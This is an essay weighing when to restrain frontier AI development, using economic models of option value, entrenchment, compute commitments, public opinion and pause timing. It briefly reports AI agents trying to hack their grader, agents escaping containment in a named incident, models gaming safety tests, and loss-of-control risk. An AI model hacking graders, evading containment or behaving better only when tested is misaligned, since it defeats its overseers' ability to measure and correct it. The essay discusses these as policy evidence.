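With these numbers, R/p is 50, so restricting early is justified only if the burden of later restriction and the harm suffered meanwhile together exceed 50. If L is still 10, the harm alone must exceed 40. If the chance of danger were 1 in 2, the combined threshold would drop to 20. The example doesn't establish that restricting later would be no more burdensome than restricting now, but it shows why a modest chance of danger doesn't automatically justify acting early.

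The example favours waiting by assuming that the government always learns the truth in time. Suppose it recognises a dangerous technology in time only nine times out of ten, and otherwise suffers a disaster of size D. Ignoring any smaller harm, the expected loss from waiting is then 0.2 × (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × D), or 1.8 + 0.02D, which exceeds 10 once D is above 410. Somebody who thinks the worst case is human extinction will put D far above 410, but somebody who thinks it is an expensive year of cyberattacks may not.

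Governments also need time to act on what they learn. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, but the law did not apply until 25 months later. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates they do now, they would grow more than a hundredfold in 25 months.

The example also understates the case for early action, because it treats a restriction as permanent. A temporary stop might cost 2 and end when the government learns whether the technology is dangerous. With the further cost of 10 if it is, the average is 4. Waiting costs 2 + 0.2H on average, so the stop is better if H exceeds 10, a quarter of the earlier figure. This assumes that the government can learn the answer during the stop. If only further development can reveal the danger, a stop delays the discovery.

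### Which choice is harder to undo?

Option value can also be a reason to delay the technology. Two 1974 papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, established the idea in environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the development is irreversible but information about its costs and benefits will improve.

Suppose damming a valley would bring a benefit of 10. There is a 1 in 5 chance that the valley has rare value, in which case preserving it is worth 30. Otherwise, preserving it is worth nothing. The average value of preserving it is 6, so a planner who compares averages will build the dam. Now suppose the planner can wait a year to learn whether the valley has rare value, and waiting reduces the benefit by 1. The planner then builds four times out of five and preserves the valley once, for an average of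 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 − 1, which is 13. This is more than the 10 from building at once, so even a planner who isn't especially afraid of risk would prefer to wait. Henry likewise found that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too readily.

In these papers the developer is the one who should wait, so whether the reasoning favours the regulator or the AI company depends on whose choice is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a law or give it an expiry date, although the National Law Review article is right that repeal is often difficult. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published the numbers that make it work and people have copied them. Delay also does permanent harm when patients die waiting for a treatment.

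LeCun's case for gradual refinement depends on mistakes being survivable. In his remarks about 1920, he says that getting AI safety slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but will not wipe out humanity. When an airliner crashes, investigators can study the wreck and engineers can correct the next design. This is a sensible approach to most uses of AI, where one failure harms a limited number of people. It offers no protection against a failure that leaves nobody able to make the correction. LeCun is confident that AI cannot fail that way, but his opponents disagree.

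### Was 2023 too early, and is 2026?

Amodei uses the argument for waiting to argue that extra time would be valuable now, a conclusion most of its supporters would reject. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" That year's models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had almost nothing relevant to study. Today's models can do all these things. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

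*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei co-wrote in 2016, described reward hacking, where an AI system games the measure of its success instead of doing the job. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents did much the same when they tried to hack their grader. Researchers had evidently been able to identify the problem while AI was far weaker, but they had not solved it, which fits Amodei's view that researchers need capable models to develop solutions.

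He says less about institutions. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Yoshua Bengio discussed the 2023 letter and asked for more research in the social sciences, changes in every country and international treaties. None of these requires a powerful model to study, and neither do most of Amodei's proposals from September 2026, such as placing outside evaluators inside companies, changing the law so that companies can coordinate, and negotiating with China. If governments had begun this work in 2023, they might have had inspectors in place before the July incident.

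However, governments could have built these institutions without a pause, while the companies carried on, and Amodei gave the Senate his case for regulation in July 2023. They mainly lacked political support. The ModelTalk hosts discuss why the Hugging Face hack got through to the public when years of talk about extinction had not, and a pause in 2023 would have produced no such event. The lack of these institutions is therefore a stronger reason to criticize governments than to criticize Amodei's view of the 2023 letter.

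People can also say "too early" at any stage. Krzanich said it in 2017. In 2023 Gil wanted the technology to mature further, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity article asked Congress to stay out for at least a year. In 2025 the National Law Review article still described AI as in its "dynamic infancy". Each may have been right at the time, but anyone who recommends waiting should say what would end the wait, or the advice will apply indefinitely. The Center for Growth and Opportunity article did give a minimum period, which ended in May 2024, and Gil's condition for ending the wait was an existential risk.

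Amodei's argument can be abused in the same way, because next year's models will always teach researchers more than this year's. Somebody in 2029 could dismiss the models of 2026 as too primitive to learn much from. Amodei avoids this by naming the abilities he was waiting for and pointing out that models now have them. Waiting another year now makes sense only if people will learn enough in that year to justify the added risk, which grows as the models improve.

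Some of his critics agree that it is time to slow AI development but think researchers need longer than he expects. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, does not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and he wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

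## Is restraint cheaper while research is young?

In the numerical example that favoured waiting, a restriction cost the same whether a government imposed it now or later. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and society, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that restricting a technology later usually costs more.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can still control a technology early in its life, but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, he wrote, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

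Collingridge argued that a technology becomes harder to control as it matures, mainly because other technologies adapt to it, so changing it means changing them too. He called this entrenchment. Oil companies, for example, began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines knocking. Carmakers then designed engines that needed the fuel, and refiners installed equipment to make it. When the United States started to remove the lead in the 1970s, it needed different engines, refinery equipment and petrol pumps, and it did not ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996.

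Collingridge concluded that, since nobody can predict a technology's effects, societies should prefer technologies whose mistakes are cheap to correct, though people often cite his dilemma as a reason to act early. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its control cost. This cost is usually lower for many small units than for a few large ones, and lower for projects with low fixed costs and short lead times. He accepted that large plants often produce more cheaply, but he thought societies should avoid decisions that they cannot take in small steps. A frontier data centre does badly by this standard because it is huge, expensive and full of specialised equipment.

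The dilemma has held up only partly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, compares it with about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators usually fell behind and then caught up. People who wanted controls often lost at first, but as an activity grew, it became easier to show that its harms justified action, and engineers found cheaper ways to comply. The article acknowledges that catching up is good enough only if the damage in the meantime is reversible. Still, its history suggests that some of the costs of control fall as a technology matures.

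### Money already promised

In 2017 very little money depended on frontier AI. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing that year, according to its tax filing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, more than a thousand times what OpenAI spent on cloud computing in all of 2017.

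AI companies have also promised to spend far more. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by November, Anthropic's amended share-sale prospectus put its total spending commitments at about $895.4 billion. The billion dollars that Intel had invested in AI when Krzanich said it was too early to regulate AI would cover about five days of the payments Anthropic must make over the next year.

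About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as financing and regulatory approval, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). From March, Anthropic can end its contract with SpaceX at 90 days' notice. But it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers.

The cost of pausing is, strictly, whatever the chips would otherwise have produced, not the money a company owes either way. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went on serving customers, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic has more demand than it can meet, so a pause in training would free chips for paying customers. If, pessimistically, the two-thirds devoted to research sat idle for six months, Anthropic would waste roughly $23 billion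 of the about $70 billion due over the year. That is a lot of money, but it is less than a third of what Anthropic raised in November by selling shares.

A pause of several years would be much harder to survive. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was running at about $68 billion a year. The company has to keep growing to pay its bills, and it has grown largely by selling better models. A long government-ordered pause might therefore bankrupt a company that owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

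Collingridge described how such commitments reinforce themselves. Energy planners who feared shortages built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand, and consumers then used more because supply was plentiful. Anthropic books most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its capacity in the third quarter, it had to buy $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It has responded by signing longer contracts, which are cheaper per chip but make it more expensive to change course.

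The wider economy also has more at stake now. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, sold $830 million of data-centre products in the year to January 2017 and about $115 billion in the year to January 2025. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025. His figure greatly overstates what the United States would lose in a slowdown, because it imports much of the equipment. Even so, a finance minister would now have to take account of a pause in AI, which was not the case in 2017.

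### Customers, shareholders and the military

Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had the year before. Taking Anthropic's models away would now disrupt thousands of organisations. A pause would leave those models in place, so the disruption it would cause users has grown much less than the disruption from a ban on existing models.

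Shareholders have more reason to object to a pause, since the price of their shares depends on future growth. In 2017 OpenAI was a non-profit with no shares to sell. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, had raised $75 billion in June. Small investors could buy Anthropic's shares through ordinary brokers.

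Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft together invested another $26 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Alphabet's Google rents computers to Anthropic, owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion and sells competing models. A slowdown at one company would hurt the others, which is close to what Collingridge meant by entrenchment.

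Rosenbacke and colleagues' conclusion that the capital behind AI will not let the companies slow down is too strong so far. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and not to bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Outside shareholders cannot easily overrule him, since the founders hold 50.1% of the vote and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. But the delay lasted only several weeks, which tests his promise much less than a year's delay would if competitors were taking Anthropic's customers.

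The industry also has more money for politics. Elon Musk spent $474 million on the 2026 American elections, a record for one donor, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). His total is a poor measure of lobbying against restraint, because the money went to Republicans and conservative groups as well as candidates who favoured AI, and Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

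There is less evidence on military reliance. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let its contract lapse. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon over military-use agreements in 2026. Both disputes were about how the military may use AI, not how fast companies develop it. However, an army that plans around a model has a reason to want the next model.

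Published knowledge is the one obstacle to later restraint that neither money nor politics can remove. In June 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and nobody can now withdraw it. This is a strong argument for early restraint, but the first half of Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee when it is new. The paper was about translating between languages, and few readers in 2017 could have guessed that it was worth keeping secret.

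### Grace's case for trying

People who feared AI had years to argue for restraint before most of this money arrived. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that they had mostly dismissed the idea without trying it. She wrote that people around her had spent some fifteen years on the extraordinarily hard task of designing a safe superintelligence, then rejected slowing AI because it would mean coordinating too many people. She wanted them to judge both projects by the same standard of ambition. She admitted that she was describing her own corner of the field, and she was unsure whether any particular measure was a good idea.

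Grace answered the common objection that valuable technologies are inevitable by arguing that societies have held back several for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear energy and human cloning. Economic incentives are often weak even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

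She also wasn't worried that regulators might not understand AI. She argued that slowing a broad area of activity takes much less understanding than steering it, and that badly informed rules routinely slow things down by accident. That is probably true, but opponents of early regulation complain about this same accidental slowing.

Her reply to the fear of losing an arms race uses a simple game. Two players each own 10 units. Building AI costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. If nothing can go wrong, each player should build whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50% chance that any building destroys everything. A player's average gain or loss becomes:

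| | The other player builds | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This player builds | −6 | −1 |
| This player holds back | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. With these payoffs, the players should always build if the chance of disaster is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy each other in between. Grace made up the numbers, and she points out that human extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of the research. If the disaster were a loss of 1,000 units, the 45% threshold would fall to just under 1%. A bigger prize for winning would raise it again. The game shows that having a competitor isn't enough to make racing sensible, though it doesn't prove that companies or countries are in this position.

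The last big objection was that nobody could persuade enough people. Grace quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who predicted that regulation would fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace thought the public was already receptive, and guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown.

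Events have since tested her guess about the leaders. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the direction was right. The results so far are modest. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators more access, and Anthropic delayed one training project. Winning over the leaders has not been enough, because each believes no company can slow down alone.

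Her charge that nobody had tried was outdated within months, when the open letter of March 2023 appeared. But the letter was only a request, so we can learn little from its failure about what a law would have achieved.

### From many laboratories to a few companies

A government that wanted to restrain AI in 2017 would have struggled to find the right projects. The largest model in the transformer paper took three and a half days to train on eight graphics processors, equipment that a university department could afford. Thousands of laboratories around the world could have run a similar experiment.

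Frontier AI now depends on a few developers and chip makers. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, control tends to work well where the risk is concentrated in a few facilities with technically competent operators, as in nuclear power. This concentration favours restraining development later rather than earlier, particularly since chips are much easier to track than ideas.

Development is concentrated only at the frontier. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, more developers can reach any given level of capability. Grace quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, who expected that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. His numbers are guesses, but the trend is hard to dispute. Each year, governments may therefore find it easier to restrict the newest models but harder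 to stop people from building models as capable as last year's.

A regulator would have to watch only a few companies, but those companies have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake. Scattered academics would have been hard to find, but they could not have paid for much lobbying.

### Public opinion and the data centre votes

Byrnes's prediction about voters looks weaker than it did in 2022. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still about half in 2025. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025, 64% of American adults wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted nobody to develop it at all.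 The institute campaigns for such a policy, and the figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would.

In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, which AI needs, and chose restrictions in all but one, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Twenty-one of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned data centres outright and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. A Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents, where voters sided with the industry.

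Other counts differ slightly. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, found that 46 of the 47 measures decided so far in 2026 favoured tighter limits (Chen, 2026, *Election results 2026*). Technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance, cited by Mother Jones. Even so, 77% of voters rejected the development of data centres.

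Polls from the same year point the same way, although the answers depend on the question. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) covers two of them:

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, August | Data centres in people's own communities | 75% opposed | The New Republic |
| Pew Research Center | A new data centre in people's own area | About 60% uncomfortable | Fox 2 Detroit |
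| Ohio Northern University, October | Building data centres in people's own communities | 55% of Ohio adults opposed | Fox 2 Detroit |
| Bowling Green State University, October | A temporary ban on building data centres | 71% of Ohioans in favour | Trapnell |

In the two Ohio polls, more people supported a temporary ban than opposed data centres in their own communities. The polls may have reached different kinds of people, but a temporary ban could also appeal to those who would accept a data centre later, on better terms. If so, a pause might be more popular than outright opposition to AI.

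Neither the four polls nor the ballots included a question about slowing AI, however. Voters complained mainly about electricity bills, water, noise and land. Someone can oppose a data centre next door and still look forward to better models, and a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", and the results are good evidence that politicians can oppose the AI industry and win. They are much weaker evidence that voters would support a pause in training, especially one that required them to give something up.

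### Which costs rise and which fall

As AI has matured, a slowdown has become more expensive for companies, their suppliers and their investors, and nobody can control the methods that researchers have already published. But governments now find it easier to identify the projects that matter, and politicians risk less by trying to restrict them. A pause in 2017 would have wasted very little money, but no government knew which projects to stop, and few voters were asking it to stop any.

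Restraint at the frontier is probably easier to organise now than it was in 2017, but it will probably be more expensive in 2028 than it is today. So few companies can train frontier models that further concentration would do little to make restraint easier, and their number may rise again if methods get cheaper. Financial commitments are still growing quickly. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, went from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later. Public support for restraint could grow further, perhaps after another serious incident, but it could also shrink as more people come to rely on AI in their jobs.

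Collingridge's own remedy could limit that increase even before governments decide whether to slow AI. Developers could insist on compute contracts that let them suspend payments if a regulator orders a pause, or that can be ended at short notice, as Anthropic's contract with SpaceX can. Governments could make such clauses compulsory for the largest training projects. Suppliers would charge more for these terms, as they already do for short-term compute, and developers would pay that premium even if no pause came.

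## Does a delay buy more safety early or late?

Even a delay that has few downsides isn't worthwhile if it makes nobody safer. Several researchers have built mathematical models of when a delay does the most good. Their answers differ mainly because they make different assumptions about where the danger comes from and how much safety researchers can learn at each stage.

### State risk and step risk

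In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk comes from being in a dangerous situation and grows with the time spent there. Step risk comes from a particular change and ends when the change is complete. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, because running twice as fast does not halve the danger. An AI company takes a state risk for as long as it keeps a model capable of serious hacking, and a step risk when it trains a stronger model whose behaviour nobody yet knows.

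Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which adds state risk but does not change step risk unless people use the time to make the steps safer. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

The size of these effects is easiest to see with a hazard rate, which is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). Suppose running existing models carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and the steps to some target level of capability add 0.3 in total, however long they take. A company that gets there in 10 months accumulates a hazard of 0.4, or a 33% chance of catastrophe. One that takes 20 months accumulates 0.5, or 39%, so a delay raises the risk if nobody uses it to improve safety. If researchers used the slower schedule to halve both kinds of hazard, the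 total would fall to 0.25, or 22%.

In 2014 Bostrom was thinking mostly about the state risk of a world without advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book, he judged this risk low compared with the step risk from AI itself, which is a reason to take one's time. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule for weighing the two. Waiting is worthwhile as long as another year of safety work proportionally increases the chance of success by more than the chance of some other disaster that year. More recent risk models also include the danger from AI systems already running, which grows as they improve. Timing matters much more in these models, because a pause is more dangerous at a high level of capability than at a low one.

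### Four ways to pace development

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the American government could impose on its own:

- A temporary pause, during which companies spend all their compute on serving customers.
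- Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research.
- An age limit on the models that companies use for AI research, for example nine months since the end of training.
- A ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group would begin with the pause, because it needs almost no preparation, and then move to either minimum shares or an age limit. It considers a risk ceiling the best rule in principle, because a ceiling restrains companies only when restraint reduces danger, but also the easiest to implement badly. A 1% monthly risk is very high by the standards of other industries. The group notes that American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

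One difficulty with minimum shares is that regulators cannot easily tell safety research from capabilities research. The group proposes making companies publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that hid capabilities research in its safety share would then pay for discoveries that its competitors got free.

The AI Futures Project leans towards slowing down late. Fixed shares of compute add most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks more of it should come later, because haste is more dangerous then and smarter models can help more with safety research. Still, it is confident that governments should start aggressive pacing by roughly the Automated Coder, its name for the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027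 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be a good idea.

### Gan's model of a ceiling and a deadline

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the group's numbers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) to model the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In this model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI.

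At full speed, a company in the model allocates 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, while its total compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling the compute for capabilities research doubles the speed of that research, and better models also speed it up by a factor of ten over the whole period. Capability therefore rises slowly for more than a year, and the last three months bring the second half of the gain and three quarters of the danger.

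Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the current model's state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the speed of capability growth. The hazard halves each time S rises by about 0.69. Extra compute has diminishing returns for safety research. If a company moved all its compute into safety, the safety share would be 20 times as large, but knowledge would grow only 2.74 times as fast.

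Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the hazard and a limit on the delay. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The limit is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

The arithmetic goes as follows:

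1. With no safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Cutting it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months.
4. The company has 30 months, made up of the 18 it needs at full speed and the 12 that the deadline allows.

The two promises may be compatible, but only if safety research is productive enough. If it were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short to keep both promises under any rule. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because it is calculated as if the company could put everything into safety and still build the final model.

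Gan offers a workable policy called learn-then-replay. For the first 12 months, the company stops improving its models and devotes all its compute to safety. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late. By then its total compute has quadrupled, so the research that used to take 50% of its compute takes only 12.5%, and the company puts the remaining 87.5% into safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75% figure assumes more productive safety research.

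Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss looks mild only because AI services become much more valuable towards the end. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, a gentler version with 7.5 months of learning also leaves a risk of 8%, and customers lose 4.1%.

### How much of this is built in?

These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and as Gan says, nobody has measured the quantities behind them. Other people put the danger much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and the median answers in surveys of AI researchers are between 5% and 10%. A lower starting risk would not change the feasibility arithmetic, because Gan would scale the ceiling down with it, but it would make a year without customers much harder to justify.

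The more serious problem is how Gan set the productivity of safety research. The AI Futures Project guessed that a risk ceiling could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and Gan chose the productivity at which a 12-month pause at the start would achieve the same reduction. The model therefore cannot be evidence that a well-used year makes AI safer, because Gan assumed that it does. The assumption also biases the comparison between early and late pauses. The AI Futures Project liked risk ceilings partly because they would slow development late, when models are most dangerous, whereas Gan credits the whole reduction to a pause at the start.

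The model is more useful for comparing policies with one another. In one set of comparisons, Gan adjusted each rule to use the same 12 months of delay, except for one that causes no delay, and varied the assumptions about safety research in ten ways. The change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points, was:

| Rule | Main scenario | Range across ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15 to −71 |
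| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | −54.8 | −21 to −68 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | −12.3 | −6 to −17 |
| Risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24 to −74 |
| Age limit on research models | −6.8 | +12 to −36 |
| Larger safety share taken from customers, no delay | −29.1 | −7 to −44 |

Two pauses of the same length differ by more than 40 points because one company studies safety during the pause and the other sells services. Moving compute from customers to safety research without any delay does more good than the pause in which the company sells services.

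The risk ceiling, which the AI Futures Project likes best, has the least predictable effect. In these comparisons, the company slows down only when its hazard reaches the ceiling. When safety research is weak, the company stays near the ceiling for so long that the total risk is higher than it would have been at full speed. A regulator could avoid this by making companies prepare in advance, as in learn-then-replay.

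### Early and late pauses in the same model

Gan's formula for the value of one more month of pause, when the company afterwards resumes the path it would have followed anyway, is:

value = m × A − w

A is the total hazard still ahead, m is the share of it that a month of research removes, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. At the start, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes a net 0.117 of hazard. As development goes on, less hazard remains for research to reduce, and the current model becomes more dangerous to keep. By month 15.9 of the 18, another month's pause has no net benefit.

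This favours an early pause, but it assumes that research on weak models is as productive as research on strong ones, and that its lessons never go out of date. Gan relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its research compute into safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Fall in risk, starting at month 0 | Fall in risk, best start |
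|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting to slow down is noticeably better only if research conditions improve later and early lessons also lose their value. If early lessons keep their value, those learned at the start protect a company throughout, and that outweighs a tripling of research productivity later.

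Pausing too late can sacrifice far more than pausing too early. A pause that starts too early gives up about three percentage points under the assumptions most favourable to waiting. Under the assumptions in the first row, a company that waits until month 16.7 gains nothing from a year's pause and has missed a 60-point reduction. Capability grows so quickly at the end that officials aiming for a late pause would have to time it to within a few weeks.

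When Gan slows the transition by stretching the full-speed period from 18 to 36 months, the best time to start a pause under the last row's assumptions moves to month 26, and pausing immediately is about six points worse.

A strict ceiling can also push a pause later. Suppose productivity is tripled, knowledge fades, and the regulator allows a hazard of 0.15 a month, three times the original ceiling. Only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. If the company pauses earlier, what it learns fades too much by the end to keep the final models under the limit. If it pauses later, it has already exceeded the limit. Starting at month 9.2 would minimize total risk, but that is too early to comply. A regulator who cares about the overall chance of catastrophe might therefore do better without a monthly limit.

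All of this concerns a fairly late stage of AI development. Month 0 is when the Automated Coder arrives, which the AI Futures Project estimates is probably at least a year away. Gan's result doesn't show that a pause in 2017 or 2023 would have been worth more than one in 2027, and it doesn't test a pause today.

### Bostrom's case for stopping at the end

Bostrom now favours a late pause. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) divides the future into a first phase, before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a second phase, in which AGI exists but its developers have not yet released it. Safety research makes moderate progress in the first phase, because researchers can only study weaker, related systems. Once AGI exists, they get what he calls a "safety windfall", because they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed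 up their work.

Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, a return to the earlier pace for several years, and finally very slow progress. He concludes that, under a wide range of assumptions, the best policy is to pause for a few months to a few years once the system is ready. In many cases, he also favors speeding up development before that point to get the benefits sooner. This is partly because he counts only the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of ordinary causes while they wait.

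Bostrom and Gan differ most over how dangerous it is to keep a powerful system that nobody has released. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe comes mainly from the launch. He also considers a case where the world becomes more dangerous once AGI exists, in which he doubles the ordinary death rate to 1 in 20 a year. In Gan's model, the state hazard of the final system at full speed is about 0.6 a month, more than 100 times as high. A one-month pause just before the end would carry a risk of over 40%, which no sudden gain in knowledge could offset.

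Neither figure is based on measurements. Bostrom's assumption holds if developers can contain a powerful system while they study it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped, although they were much weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind. That is only one incident, and companies have since had reason to improve their containment, but it suggests that a late pause is riskier than he assumes.

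Bostrom also models safety tests, which dangerous systems fail more often. Each result changes the developer's estimate of the risk, so the best plan is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is a strong argument against fixing the length of a pause in advance. But the tests in his model are good at spotting very dangerous systems and poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and he assumes that systems do not behave better when they recognise a test.

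### Learning from use

Economists have asked a related question about how fast people should adopt a new technology when they do not yet know its harms. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), presents a model in which a technology may cause a disaster and people learn more about that risk over time. If disaster comes, some of the industries that have adopted it cannot switch back, so the paper recommends adopting slowly at first and speeding up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. When the possible damage grows in line with the technology's productivity, faster improvement calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose.

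Joshua Gans (2025), an economist at the University of Toronto, reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He points out that people often discover a technology's harms only by using it. If so, slow adoption delays the discovery, so faster adoption can be better, particularly when adoption is easy to reverse.

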